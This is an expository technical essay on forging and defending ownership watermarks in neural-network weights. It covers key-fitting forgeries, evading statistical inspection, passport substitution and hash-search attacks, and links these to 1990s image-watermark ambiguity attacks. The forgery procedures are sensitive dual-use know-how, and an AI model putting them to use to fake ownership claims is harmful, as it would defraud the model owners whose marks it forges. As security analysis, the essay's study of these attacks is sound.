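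Suppose the decoder isn't linear in the key, but applies tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, to each product before adding them up. With the host vector and row from the worked example, the sum is about 0.18, so the bit is 1. The shift formula no longer gives the right answer, because each squashed product responds differently to a change in the row. Bob can still calculate how fast the sum changes with each entry of the row. These slopes are about 0.39, −0.17, 0.10 and 0.38. Taking one gradient step, by subtracting the slopes from the row, gives (0.61, 2.17, −1.10, 0.12). The sum is then about −0.18, so the decoder reads a 0.

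Bob has lost some guarantees, however. Four squashed products can never add up to more than 4, so some margins are now impossible, and gradient descent might get stuck with a more elaborate decoder. Flipping works for tanh, but it won't work for every function. Trial and error is more dependable. If each bit has its own part of the key, and a randomly drawn part gives each bit value about half the time, Bob still needs only about two draws per bit, regardless of how the decoder works.

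The owner has a reason to choose a decoder that Bob can differentiate. Li and colleagues point out that she can't train the mark into the model unless she can compute how the embedding loss changes with the weights. When the decoder consists of ordinary neural-network operations, Bob can use the same calculation to find how the loss changes with the key. Some schemes don't allow this. A key that selects positions, like the direct key, can work for the owner without having a gradient Bob can use, though this didn't protect the direct key from forgery.

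### A neural network as the key

Uchida and colleagues suggested decoders with several layers because they hoped to fit longer signatures into a layer of the marked model and thought a non-linear method might resist overwriting. They were not trying to prevent forgery. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) built such a decoder, a small three-layer neural network that takes weights from the marked model and outputs the signature. The decoder's own weights, θ, are the secret key.

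The owner trains the decoder together with the model, adjusting the decoder's parameters θ as well as the host weights, so the earlier limit on watermark length no longer applies. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded 256-bit strings and a 128 × 128 pixel colour logo. The embedding losses for the strings were between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred times lower than in the 2017 experiment, although the two experiments used different networks.

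When the key is trained, the decoder could learn to ignore its input and output the owner's message every time. Wang and Kerschbaum prevent this by also training it to output random messages for the weights of unmarked models. Their procedure alternates between two updates. The first changes θ so that the decoder outputs the owner's message for the marked model and random messages for the others. The second changes the marked model's weights so that the decoder recovers the message more clearly and the model still performs its task.

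Bob can forge a signature by running half of the owner's published procedure, updating θ but not the model. He supplies the stolen weights, his own message and some unmarked weights for comparison, and fits θ to them by gradient descent.

Bob may not even need gradients for most of the forgery, because the last layer of an ordinary neural network is linear in its own weights. He could fill the earlier layers with random numbers, pass the stolen weights through them and treat the output as a new host vector. Flipping and shifting then work on the last layer as they did on the original key. But different models may look similar after passing through the same random layers, and his key would then extract his message from other people's models too. In that case, he would have to train against unmarked models, as the owner does.

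This could make forgery take much more computation. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked models for each of their three tasks. Bellafqira and Coatrieux object to the amount of computation, noting that training one ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection takes about 14 days on a graphics card of the time. Training 500 would take one card about 19 years. Bob might need only a few models from a public website, but it isn't known how many he would need to convince a judge who tested his key on a range of unmarked networks. Wang and Kerschbaum tested their scheme against detection, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, but did not report a forgery test.

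They ran a related check in which two owners embedded the same logo in models with the same architecture and training data, and each trained a separate decoder. One owner's decoder produced only a very blurred image from the other's model. So an honestly trained key doesn't extract its message from someone else's model by accident, but the check didn't test a key that someone had deliberately fitted to that model.

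The best published evidence that gradient descent can forge a signature through a highly non-linear decoder comes from Fan and colleagues' other attack, on trigger images. The key is a set of pictures, the signature is the list of labels that the network should give them, and the whole network acts as the decoder. Fan and colleagues assigned random labels to ordinary pictures and added faint noise to each one. They then froze the network and adjusted only the noise until the network gave every picture its assigned label. This took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the training time, twice as long as their forgery of the weight watermark. Passing gradients through every layer of an image classifier therefore did little to slow the attack. Trigger images are easier to forge than a 256-bit string in one respect, because each picture is a separate small problem, whereas all the bits in a RIGA decoder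 share its earlier layers.

Wang and Kerschbaum argue that extra layers in the decoder make the secret key harder to guess, and Bellafqira and Coatrieux agree. This defends well against an attacker who wants Alice's key, for example to erase her watermark. But Bob wants a key of his own, and a decoder with more parameters gives him more keys to choose from.

RIGA's formal definition of unforgeability has the same gap because it covers only keys drawn at random. It requires that a random key be equally likely to extract a given message from any two models, so that the weights reveal nothing about the key. The 2017 decoder with a random key meets this requirement exactly, since the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶ for every nonzero host vector, but Bob can still compute a matching key.

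For protection, Wang and Kerschbaum rely on a step outside the decoder: the owner commits to her key and has the commitment timestamped, which limits when a claimant can choose a key. Another approach derives the signature from the key with a hash, so that Bob can't choose the two separately. Yao and colleagues say that such a hash works by blocking the calculation of gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hash also stops reading off and flipping, which don't use gradients. Both forgeries require Bob to change either the key or the signature without changing the other.

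## Whether an examiner can tell a forged key from a real one

When Alice's key and Bob's key both verify, the judge can still ask an examiner to study the entries of each key and the sums that the decoder computes before it converts them to bits. Alice drew her key before training, but Bob fitted his to the finished weights, and a careless forgery shows traces of that fitting. Bob can remove these traces if he knows what the examiner will look for.

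### Histograms of the keys

Fan and colleagues plotted histograms of the entries of a real key and a forged one and found them "hardly distinguishable". The histograms of the decoded sums differed, but the difference disappeared once the decoder converted the sums to bits. They compared the plots by eye and did not report a statistical test.

The entries of a forged key should look like those of a real one. If Bob flips the sign of a row, its entries still follow the same bell curve, because the curve is symmetric. If he shifts the row along the host vector, he spreads a small change over hundreds of entries. When Uchida and colleagues applied a random key to an unmarked network, the embedding loss was 1.066, which fits a host vector of length ‖w‖ ≈ 2. To get a margin of 7.6 from that network, about what an honest owner achieves, Bob has to give each row a component of 3.8 along the host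 vector. A random row of 576 entries has a length of about 24, so this raises the standard deviation of the key's entries only from 1 to about 1.01.

Nobody would see the difference in a histogram, but an examiner who calculated the standard deviation of all 147,456 entries would notice it, because that figure varies by chance by only about 0.002. Bob can hide the difference by shrinking every entry by 1%, which barely reduces his margins.

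### Wide margins

The sums look more promising. An honest owner's sums lie far from zero, so Uchida and colleagues suggested using them as a confidence score.

Such a score would reveal Bob's forgery if he only read off the bits of their unmarked network. His sums would be about 1.6 away from zero on average, and 38% of them would be within 1 of zero, where the softened output is between 0.27 and 0.73.

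However, Uchida and colleagues wanted to know whether a network contained a mark, and they had drawn the key themselves. When a claimant supplies the key, wide margins show only that the key fits the weights, and Bob can give each row whatever margin he likes. To learn what a genuine key's histogram looks like, he could mark a small network of his own and copy the spread of its sums. The difference Fan and colleagues saw in the sums probably depended on when they stopped optimising the forged key.

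### Averaging the rows

A better test checks whether the key and the signature are correlated. Alice draws her key independently of her signature, so row j of her key carries no information about bit j of her signature. In a forged pair, the rows and bits are correlated because Bob matched them using the same host vector.

The examiner multiplies each row by its sⱼ (1 or −1, according to the bit) and averages the results:

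v = (1/T) Σⱼ sⱼXⱼ

The test statistic is ‖v‖², the sum of the squares of the entries of v. The figures that follow are calculated, not taken from a published experiment, and assume the claimant drew the original key entries independently from the standard normal distribution.

For a genuine pair, multiplying by sⱼ does not change a row's distribution, since a normal row with its sign reversed is still a normal row. Each entry of v is the average of T independent normal numbers, so it has variance 1/T. The sum of the squares of the M entries has mean M/T and standard deviation √(2M)/T. For T = 256 bits and M = 576 host numbers, the mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.13.

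If Bob reads off his bits or flips rows to get the signature he wants, every row leans towards the host vector after multiplication by sⱼ. A random row's component in that direction is a standard normal number, with an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Averaging the rows largely cancels their components in the other directions but not this lean, which adds about 0.80², or 0.64, to the squared length. The result is about 2.88, which is 4.8 standard deviations above the genuine value.

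Alice's key also verifies, so her rows lean towards the host vector w after the multiplication. But she fixed her rows and bits before training, which fixed the length of v, and training then turned w towards v. The examiner should therefore measure the length of v, not how closely it lines up with w.

The gap between forged and genuine pairs stays at about 0.64 whatever the size of the layer, but the standard deviation grows with M. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is therefore about 0.64T/√(2M). For a 256-bit signature in the three layers that Uchida and colleagues marked, the calculation gives:

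| Host numbers | Genuine pair | Read-off or flipped pair | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 2.25 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 1,152 | 4.50 | 5.13 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| 2,304 | 9.00 | 9.63 | 0.27 | 2.4 |

In the smallest layer, a cutoff halfway between the two values would wrongly flag about 1% of honest owners and miss about 1% of these forgeries. In the largest layer, both error rates would be about 12%, which is far too high for a test that might decide who owns a model. This is a problem for owners because larger layers resist overwriting better. A longer signature helps, because the gap grows in proportion to T. With 512 bits in the largest layer, the gap is back to 4.8 standard deviations, and Uchida and colleagues embedded 512 bits in that layer without visible loss of accuracy.

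The test also depends on the assumption that the key's entries average zero. If an honest owner's software drew entries with an average of 0.1 instead, and the signature was all ones, the squared length in the smallest layer would be about 8, and the examiner would take the owner for a forger. A signature of random bits would avoid this problem because its positive and negative signs would largely cancel the bias.

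### The same statistic in computer science

Researchers have studied nearly the same statistic in property testing, the field concerned with how few examples it takes to check whether a function has some property. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) gives a test for whether a plane separates the points labelled 1 from the points labelled −1. The test multiplies the dot product of each pair of random points (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) by their two labels, then averages over all the pairs. The expected value is 2/π, or about 0.64, if a plane through the origin set the labels, and zero if the labels are random.

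With rows as points and bits as labels, ‖v‖² contains exactly these products, plus the product of each row with itself, which accounts for the 2.25 in the genuine case. Balcan and colleagues note that a test of this kind can classify labels as random even when some plane fits them perfectly. The test should do this with Alice's key, even though the trained host vector fits its bits.

The test is practical because it uses every pair of rows in the key. A 256-row key has 32,640 pairs. Using each row only once would leave 128 pairs and shrink the gap in the smallest layer from 4.8 standard deviations to 0.3.

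They also proved that no test can do much better. Apart from a logarithmic factor, any test needs at least about √M random points to tell plane-set labels from random ones. For a host vector of a million numbers, that suggests a test would need a signature of very roughly a thousand bits. The proof covers tests that use only the points and labels. The examiner also has the host vector, so the proof doesn't rule out a better test that uses the weights.

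*Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) builds new tests on this statistic. It uses the fact that, for a given share of ones, no other labelling rule gives the statistic a larger expected value than a plane does. If Bob reads off bits with a non-linear decoder, his rows will therefore generally lean less consistently in one direction, and an examiner who averages them will learn less.

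### Passing the test on purpose

Bob can beat the averaged-row test by trial and error, even if the rules forbid him to edit individual rows. Suppose the examiner rejects any pair more than two standard deviations above the genuine value. In the smallest layer, about one read-off key in 240 passes by chance, so Bob can draw a few hundred keys and submit one that passes. In the largest layer, about a third of read-off keys pass.

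If the forger may edit the rows, he can pass with a single key. He computes v, removes the part that lies along the host vector, and takes 15% of what is left. He subtracts this from every row whose bit is 1 and adds it to every row whose bit is 0. The correction is perpendicular to the host vector, so none of his sums change. It moves each row by about 0.23, compared with a row length of 24, and reduces the squared length of v from 2.88 to about 2.25.

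An examiner who also checks margins can make this harder. The average margin equals the dot product of v and the host vector w, so it can't exceed the length of v times the length of w. A genuine-looking v has a length of about 1.5. On the unmarked network, where ‖w‖ is about 2, Bob's average margin could be at most about 3. To reach 7.6, he would need a v with a squared length of at least 14, which is more than 90 standard deviations too high. This check would expose a forger who simply ran the 2019 attack until his margins were wide.

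The combined check works less well on a network that Alice has marked. Her own pair is subject to the same limit, so her training must have lengthened the host vector to at least about 5 to reach margins of 7.6. Bob can use that longer vector to match her average margin while keeping v at a normal length.

The examiner could add further tests, such as measuring how much of the host vector a combination of the claimant's rows can rebuild, because training adds multiples of Alice's rows to that vector. But if Bob knows the test's formula, he can add it to the loss he minimises, or keep drawing keys until one passes. Collecting both keys before announcing the tests would help, though Bob could still prepare for the obvious ones.

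Wang and Kerschbaum trained a neural network to tell marked weights from unmarked ones. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, this detector's accuracy rose above 95% on the 2017 scheme, on DeepSigns and on RIGA. To hide the watermarks, they then added a term to the owner's training loss that rewarded weights resembling those of unmarked networks. The detector's accuracy then rarely rose above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. They disguised weights rather than keys, but Bob's task should be easier because he can change his key without having to keep a network accurate.

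Many different keys could have led an honest owner to the same host vector. If Bob could draw one at random, with the probabilities that honest marking would give them, his pair would have the same statistical properties as Alice's, and no test of the numbers could tell the two apart. It isn't known how much computation he would need, but the simple corrections already defeat the averaged-row test.

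Inspection is therefore useful mainly against careless forgers. A pair that misses the expected value by 90 standard deviations needs an explanation, but a pair that passes could come from an honest owner or from a forger who had read about the test. Evidence of how the claimant generated the key is stronger, if the procedure left no room to adjust the result. A claimant might generate the key from a short seed and show that the signature is a hash of the key, as Yao and colleagues require.

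## The general claim about invertible watermarks and its origin in images

Fan and colleagues presented their forgery as one case of a general rule about ownership marks, an idea they took from image watermarking. An image watermark is a faint pattern that the owner adds to a picture's brightness values. According to Adelsbach and Sadeghi in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, many researchers in the 1990s thought photographers could prove ownership simply by embedding a name in every picture before publishing it and later showing that the name was there. Scott Craver, Nasir Memon, Boon-Lock Yeo and Minerva Yeung, of Northern Illinois University and IBM, showed that this was not enough. In *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997), they concluded that without agreed watermarking standards, anyone could claim to own any watermarked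 image.

They had first circulated the result as an IBM research report. A note posted with that report, *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships?*, lists several names for their method, including the ambiguity attack, the inversion attack and the "IBM attack".

### Subtracting a mark from a picture

The attack works on schemes whose detector needs the unmarked original. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja explain it in *Digital Image Watermarking* with a scheme by Cox, Leighton and Shamoon. In that scheme, the owner adds a pattern of random noise to the picture's frequency components. To check a copy, the detector subtracts the original and correlates what is left with the pattern by multiplying the two position by position and adding up the products. The total is close to the pattern's sum of squares if the pattern is present and close to zero if it is absent.

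Let I be Alice's original picture and A her pattern, both written as lists of numbers. She publishes P = I + A. Bob downloads P, draws a random pattern B of his own, and subtracts it:

F = P − B = I + A − B

He then says that F is his original and that he made P by adding his mark to it. The arithmetic supports him, because P does equal F + B. The detector can now run four tests, where a dot stands for correlation:

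| Mark | Picture tested | Claimed original | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | P | I | A | A·A |
| Bob's | P | F | B | B·B |
| Alice's | F | I | A − B | A·A − A·B |
| Bob's | I | F | B − A | B·B − A·B |

Two patterns drawn independently are nearly uncorrelated, so A·B is small. With 10,000 entries of 1 or −1, A·A is 10,000 and A·B typically has a magnitude of about 100. All four tests therefore come out positive. Bob's mark even appears in I, which Alice has never shown to anyone.

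For example, take a four-pixel image I = (50, 80, 120, 90) and the patterns A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1), for which A·B = 0. Alice publishes P = I + A = (51, 81, 119, 89), and Bob's false original is F = P − B = (50, 82, 118, 90). The difference F − I = (0, 2, −2, 0) has a correlation of 4 with A, and I − F = (0, −2, 2, 0) has a correlation of 4 with B. Both correlations equal the sum of squares of the pattern.

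### The dispute procedure it defeats

Bob makes a false original because judges were expected to ask for one. *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) describes the usual procedure. The judge first looks for each claimant's mark in the disputed picture, and if only one is there, that claimant wins. If both are there, the judge asks for the unmarked originals and looks for each claimant's mark in the other's original. An "original" derived from Alice's published picture should contain her mark, while her own original should be unmarked.

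This works against a thief who only adds a second mark. Suppose Bob publishes P + B and says that P was his original. The judge finds Alice's mark in P. To look for Bob's mark in Alice's original, the judge subtracts P from I, which leaves −A, and correlates the result with B. The correlation is about zero (exactly zero in the four-pixel picture), so Alice wins. Yao and colleagues use the same reasoning when they have the owner of an overwritten network produce a copy that carries only her own mark.

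Bob subtracts his mark, which reverses the embedding step, hence the term "inversion". The evidence is then symmetrical because each claimant's original contains the other's mark, and the judge can't tell who started from whose picture. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this an authorship deadlock.

Robustness makes the deadlock worse. As Adelsbach and colleagues point out, a robust scheme tolerates the insertion of several marks, so Alice's mark survives in F even though Bob has altered the picture. For the same reason, Bob's mark seems to be present in I, which the detector treats as a slightly damaged version of P. A more fragile scheme might have lost one of the marks and broken the symmetry between the two claims.

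Ratakonda and colleagues tried to state what an owner needs to win a dispute. It must be impossible to erase her mark without visibly spoiling the picture, and she must hold a copy in which nobody else can show a mark. That copy may contain her own mark, in which case they call it a pseudo-original. If she has only ever released marked copies, every copy a thief can get contains her mark, and she alone can produce one free of other people's marks.

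The second condition is hard to guarantee, even for a detector that never uses the original. Craver and his co-authors also defeated a scheme of that kind, designed by Ioannis Pitas, by choosing a pattern that the picture already contained. Ratakonda and colleagues concluded that a detector should leave claimants as few free choices as possible. If a standard generator turns a short seed into the mark, a forger can choose only the seed. If the forger may also supply an "original" picture, every pixel in it is another choice. The 2017 watermark for neural networks leaves many choices, since its detector lets the claimant freely set 147,456 key entries.

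### Networks with no unmarked original

In the main 2017 experiments, Uchida and colleagues embedded the signature while the network was learning its task, so no finished network without the signature existed. Alice has her random starting weights and perhaps some half-trained versions. She could train a second network without the signature, but its weights would be different, and it wouldn't be evidence of where the first one came from.

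A judge who asks for originals will therefore get the same file from both claimants. Alice's master copy is at best a pseudo-original, and it fails the second condition of Ratakonda and colleagues, because Bob can use his key to read his signature from it. Bob doesn't need to make a false original. His forgery is closer to the attack on Pitas's scheme than to the subtraction, since he looks for a mark that is already there.

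Alice does have an unmarked earlier version of the model if she added her mark by fine-tuning. The judge can then check whether Bob's key also extracts his signature from that version. The match may be weaker there because Bob fitted his key to the marked weights, though he can compensate in advance by widening his margins.

Some recent schemes for language models also leave the owner with an original. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mark a finished model without retraining it. They solve a set of linear equations and write the solutions into selected rows of the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. The owner keeps the unmarked table, and the detector uses it to restore the order of a suspect copy whose entries a thief has shuffled. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot obtain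 the original weights. Keeping the original secret would not have stopped Craver's attack, in which Bob never sees Alice's original and makes his own from the marked copy. Guo and colleagues name ambiguity attacks as one of the two main threats to watermarks, but they report robustness only against attempts to remove or damage the mark.

### What counts as an ambiguity attack

In *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998) introduced the term invertibility for the weakness and proposed schemes they believed were free of it. But they did not prove that their schemes were non-invertible, or that non-invertibility would be enough to settle disputes, and other researchers later broke one of the schemes. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith wanted definitions precise enough for proofs.

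They describe a watermarking scheme as three algorithms, one that generates keys, one that embeds marks and one that detects them. The detector D takes the disputed object, the claimed original, a mark and a key, and answers true or false. (It may also take auxiliary data, such as a public cryptographic key.) An ambiguity attack is an algorithm that receives a disputed object P and, without changing it, produces a mark B, a key K and an alleged original F such that

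D(P, F, B, K) = true

although nobody ever inserted B into P. The attack may involve random choices, and it succeeds with some probability ε. An inversion attack is the special case in which P already contains somebody else's mark. In these terms, Bob carries out an inversion attack when he forges a key for a network that Alice has marked, and an ambiguity attack of the more general kind when he forges one for a network that nobody has marked.

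No scheme can make ε zero, because an attacker might guess a valid combination. Adelsbach and colleagues therefore call a scheme secure if every polynomial-time attack has a negligible chance of success. An attack runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Its chance of success is negligible if, as keys get longer, it eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in the key length.

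Their definition covers only detectors that use an original. Li and Chang (2004), in *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes*, drop the requirement that the attacker supply one, but require the key from which the mark was generated. Because it needs no original, this version is easy to apply to the 2017 watermark. The attacker receives the host vector w and must return a key X′ and a signature b′ that the decoder accepts. Bob can always do this by drawing any key and using the signature that the decoder extracts from w with that key, so the scheme fails the definition about as badly as possible.

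### The four processes

Fan and colleagues wrote a definition of their own for neural networks. It describes an ownership scheme as four processes:

- Embedding takes the training data and a signature, a set of trigger images or both, and trains a network that contains them.
- The fidelity check measures the network's performance on test data and passes it if the result is within a tolerance ε_f of a target.
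- Verification takes the network and a claimant's evidence and decides whether they match.
- Inversion is the forger's process. It must produce new evidence for a given network, the new evidence must pass verification, and the network must still pass the fidelity check.

A scheme is invertible if at least one such inversion process exists, and non-invertible otherwise. In their notation, "signature" covers both the key and the bit string.

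The fidelity check is new, since nobody in an image dispute tests whether the picture still works. Fan and colleagues included the check so that they could later make a false key fail it.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Their first proposition is that an inversion process always exists if the fidelity check does not depend on the signature or the trigger images. The 2017 watermark meets this condition because the network's accuracy does not depend on anyone's key.

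In the proof, Bob leaves the trained weights unchanged and searches for the key and bit string that minimise the detection error, which is the distance between the bits the key extracts and the bits he announces. For trigger images, he instead minimises the difference between the network's answers and the labels he wants. The network passes the fidelity check because it passed before with the same weights and the check ignores Bob's evidence.

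According to a remark in the paper, Bob must also avoid Alice's own bit string. Otherwise, the search could return Alice's key and signature, which already have a detection error of about zero.

### Where the proof falls short

The last step is correct, because if performance does not depend on the evidence, no forgery can fail the fidelity check. But Bob's evidence also has to pass verification, and for that the proof relies on minimising the detection error. The proposition's condition does not guarantee that the smallest error Bob can find will be low enough to pass.

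The step does succeed for the 2017 decoder, but for a reason unrelated to fidelity. The judge accepts any key of the right size and any string of the right length, so Bob can choose a key, extract a string from the weights with it, and claim that string as his signature with no errors. If every scheme let claimants choose both the key and the string this freely, the proposition would be true and easy to prove.

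Suppose a court keeps the 2017 decoder but adds two rules. The signature must be the claimant's registered name, written in 256 bits. The key must come from a public random-number generator, and the claimant may choose only the 128-bit seed that starts it. Alice can easily comply by picking a seed, generating her key and training her name into the network as before. The network's accuracy still doesn't depend on anyone's key, so by Proposition 1 Bob should be able to forge a claim.

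Bob almost certainly can't find a seed whose key extracts his name. If the generator's keys behave like random ones, each seed gives such a key with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any of them works is about 2⁻¹²⁸. Even if he minimises the detection error over all the permitted keys, it will still be too high.

If the court accepts 226 matching bits out of 256 to allow for some damage, as Yao and colleagues do, each seed passes with probability about 2⁻¹²⁶. About four seeds should then work for Bob, but he would have to try about 2¹²⁶ to find one. Gradient descent can't guide his search, because changing one bit of the seed changes the whole key unpredictably.

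The second case depends on what "exists" means. Fan and colleagues set no limit on how long inversion may take. Read literally, their definition makes the tolerant version of the scheme invertible, even though nobody could ever carry out the forgery. If only feasible forgeries count, the proposition is false for this scheme. The definition by Adelsbach and colleagues avoids the problem because it limits the attacker's computing time and requires only that success be very unlikely.

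Restricting what a claimant may submit was already an old idea by 2019. Ratakonda and colleagues had suggested in 1998 that image detectors accept only patterns from a standard generator, and Li and Chang later proved that a scheme of this type can be non-invertible. In their scheme the mark is statistically independent of the image, so security didn't require tying the two together. A scheme can therefore avoid Proposition 1 either by restricting the keys or by making the network's performance depend on the key, as Fan and colleagues chose to do.

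### Passports

Their remedy was the passport layer, which rescales and shifts the output of a convolutional layer. The network computes the scale and shift from the convolutional layer's weights and a secret input called a passport, so a wrong passport gives wrong values and causes mistakes. With random passports, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. When Fan and colleagues gave an attacker the training data to work out a passport, accuracy reached at most 84% on AlexNet and 70% on ResNet-18, compared with about 91% and 95% with genuine passports.

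They support this design with a second proposition, that a scheme is non-invertible if the fidelity check depends on the signature and every forged passport lowers performance by more than the tolerance. This follows from the definition, but it assumes that no good substitute passport exists, which a designer would need to show. Their evidence was that their own attacks had failed. They also set the tolerance after seeing those results, at 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18, which was just tight enough to reject the forgeries they had made.

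In 2023 Chen and colleagues reported forging substitute passports with less than 10% of the training data. Scale factors rarely change sign in ordinary training, but the trainable blocks that they had also used against the 2017 watermark made this easier. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images, an AlexNet with five passport layers reached 88.20% accuracy, compared with 88.88% for the genuine passport, and about 80% of the signature's bits were different. A ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers reached 92.11%, compared with 94.81%. Both forgeries would have been within the tolerances that Fan and colleagues set. The attack was less successful on Caltech-256, a harder set of photographs, where accuracy with ten passport layers fell from 55.43% to 47.85%.

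The attack produces the scale and shift values rather than a passport, but each value is a weighted sum of the passport's entries. Bob can therefore usually find a matching passport by solving linear equations, much as he finds a row of a key for the 2017 decoder. Yao and colleagues cite later work on passports whose designers also concluded that tying a network's performance to the passport is not enough, and added a hash that links the passport to the signature.

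## Deriving the signature from the key with a one-way function

If a judge accepts a claim only when the signature is a hash of the key, Bob can't adjust the key and the signature separately. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and changing one digit of the input changes about half of those bits. Anyone can compute the function, but the best known way to find an input that produces a chosen output is trial and error.

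Alice draws her key X as before, computes the signature b = H(X), where H is the hash function, and trains b into her network. In a dispute, the judge recomputes the hash and then runs the decoder. If Bob draws a key and uses it to extract a string, that string won't be the key's hash. If he hashes the key first and then adjusts a row to correct a wrong bit, the hash changes, and about half of his bits are wrong again.

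Another rule lets the claimant choose only a short seed, from which a public generator produces the key. This works in much the same way as deriving the signature from the key, and the same seed can also produce the signature. Under either rule, Bob can only forge a signature by guessing.

### Searching for a false alarm

Craver and his co-authors proposed this kind of defence for images in the 1990s. They hashed the original picture and used the result to generate the mark. According to Li and Memon, in *Security Models of Digital Watermarking*, a forger was expected to have to find a detectable mark first and then invert the hash. Ramkumar and Akansu pointed out that a forger could more easily alter the picture slightly, hash it, check whether the resulting mark is detectable, and repeat.

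Adelsbach and colleagues extended the objection in 2003 to any scheme that computes the mark by a one-way process from evidence the claimant supplies. The forger picks some evidence, computes the mark and runs the detector, repeating this with new evidence until the detector finds the mark. He never has to invert the one-way process, so the strength of the hash doesn't protect the owner. The number of tries he needs depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that the detector accepts a mark nobody embedded.

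Suppose a scheme uses 64-bit signatures and accepts 48 matching bits, to allow for damage. A hashed signature agrees with the extracted string in each place with probability 1/2, so the chance of passing is

2⁻⁶⁴ × [C(64,48) + C(64,49) + … + C(64,64)] ≈ 0.0000387

where C(64,48) is the number of ways to choose which 48 bits match. This is about one in 26,000.

Bob can make each try very fast. The key's entries are decimal numbers, and changing the fifteenth decimal place of one entry practically never changes the bits that the decoder extracts, but it changes the whole hash. He can therefore run the decoder once and then keep changing insignificant digits until the hash is close enough to the extracted string. At a million hashes a second, 26,000 tries take about 26 milliseconds.

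A longer signature helps a great deal if the judge requires the same share of matches. With 96 of 128 bits, about one try in 160 million succeeds, and with 192 of 256 bits, about one in 4 × 10¹⁵. But a judge who also becomes more tolerant can lose the whole benefit. For a 256-bit signature, the binomial formula gives:

| Matches required | Wrong bits allowed | Chance per try | Average search at a million tries a second |
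|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 2⁻²⁵⁶ | 4 × 10⁶³ years |
| 226 | 30 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ years |
| 205 | 51 | 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1.4 billion years |
| 192 | 64 | 2⁻⁵² | 130 years |
| 180 | 76 | 2⁻³⁵ | 8 hours |
| 160 | 96 | 2⁻¹⁵ | less than a second |

Requiring 160 of 256 bits to match gives almost exactly the same protection as requiring 48 of 64, because both thresholds are four standard deviations above the average number of matches for a random signature.

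The row for 180 matches corresponds to the 70.31% that Yao and colleagues recovered from their retrained ResNet-18. A judge who lowered the pass mark far enough to recognise that copy would also accept a signature that a forger could find by running a computer overnight. A robust watermark therefore also helps against forgery, because an owner whose watermark survives with few errors can still meet a strict pass mark.

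### Long keys with loose thresholds

A long key can make a scheme look safer than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, watermark the random noise from which a robot-control model generates its movements, rather than the model's weights. They hash a 128-bit key to produce a reference pattern and mix that pattern into the noise. To check a suspect robot, they reconstruct the noise from its movements and score how well it matches the pattern over 16 runs.

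At a threshold of 11.8, about one random key in 1,000 passed, so a forger would need about 1,000 guesses even though there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The owner's key scored 38.6 on average, so the threshold could be much higher. Liu and colleagues estimate that at a threshold of 23.1, only one random key in a billion would pass, and the owner's key still would. They got this estimate by fitting a bell curve to the scores of 1,024 random keys, so it is less certain than the figure for the lower threshold. They also tried to improve a false key step by step. It scored high on a single run but −1.3 over the group of runs, on which the true key scored 39.0.

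*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies hashing to trigger images. The owner repeatedly hashes a secret seed to produce a chain of noise-like images, and takes their labels from a digital signature, such as a hash of the owner's name. A forger can no longer adjust the images to get the labels he wants, because changing one image breaks the chain.

Choi and colleagues then calculated how many labels must match. Networks don't assign random pictures evenly across classes. When the researchers gave ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it put 99.62% of them in one class and none in five of the ten classes. Allowing for this, they concluded that requiring 14 matches out of 100 would keep a guesser's chance of success below one in ten million.

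That pass mark is far too low if the claimant can vary the labels. Bob can add a middle initial to his name and hash it again. Each new label matches the network's answer with probability 1/10, however lopsided the answers are, so each attempt has about a one in eight chance of giving 14 or more matches. Choi and colleagues say that an owner's match rate is typically much higher, and give 90% as an example. A pass mark near that level would exclude few honest owners and would stop Bob from passing by trying different names.

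### Few valid marks and a tiny false-alarm rate

Adelsbach and colleagues had shown that one-way marks fail when false alarms are common. In 2004, Li and Chang proved that these marks can be secure when false alarms are extremely rare.

They treat a picture I as a list of n numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. A mark W is a list of n entries, each 1 or −1. Alice picks a secret seed of m bits, and a generator f expands it into her mark. She publishes

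P = I + kW, with k = 1/100

The detector correlates P with a claimed mark, without using the original picture. It accepts the mark if the total is at least n/200, half the average total for Alice's own mark. The claimant must also show a seed that generates the mark.

Requiring a seed prevents an easy forgery. If every list of 1s and −1s were valid, Bob could write down the sign of each number in the picture and claim the result as his mark. Every product would then be positive, and the total would be about 0.8n, or 160 times the threshold. With the seed requirement, at most 2ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible lists are valid, and Li and Chang set m = √n. For a picture of a million numbers, the seed has 1,000 bits and at most one list in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ is valid, so Bob's list of signs is almost certainly invalid.

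The generator must be cryptographically secure, meaning no efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random bits. Li and Chang use one designed by Blum, Blum and Shub. It starts from a seed. At each step, it squares the current number, keeps the remainder after division by a product of two large primes, and outputs the last binary digit of that remainder. Its security depends on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

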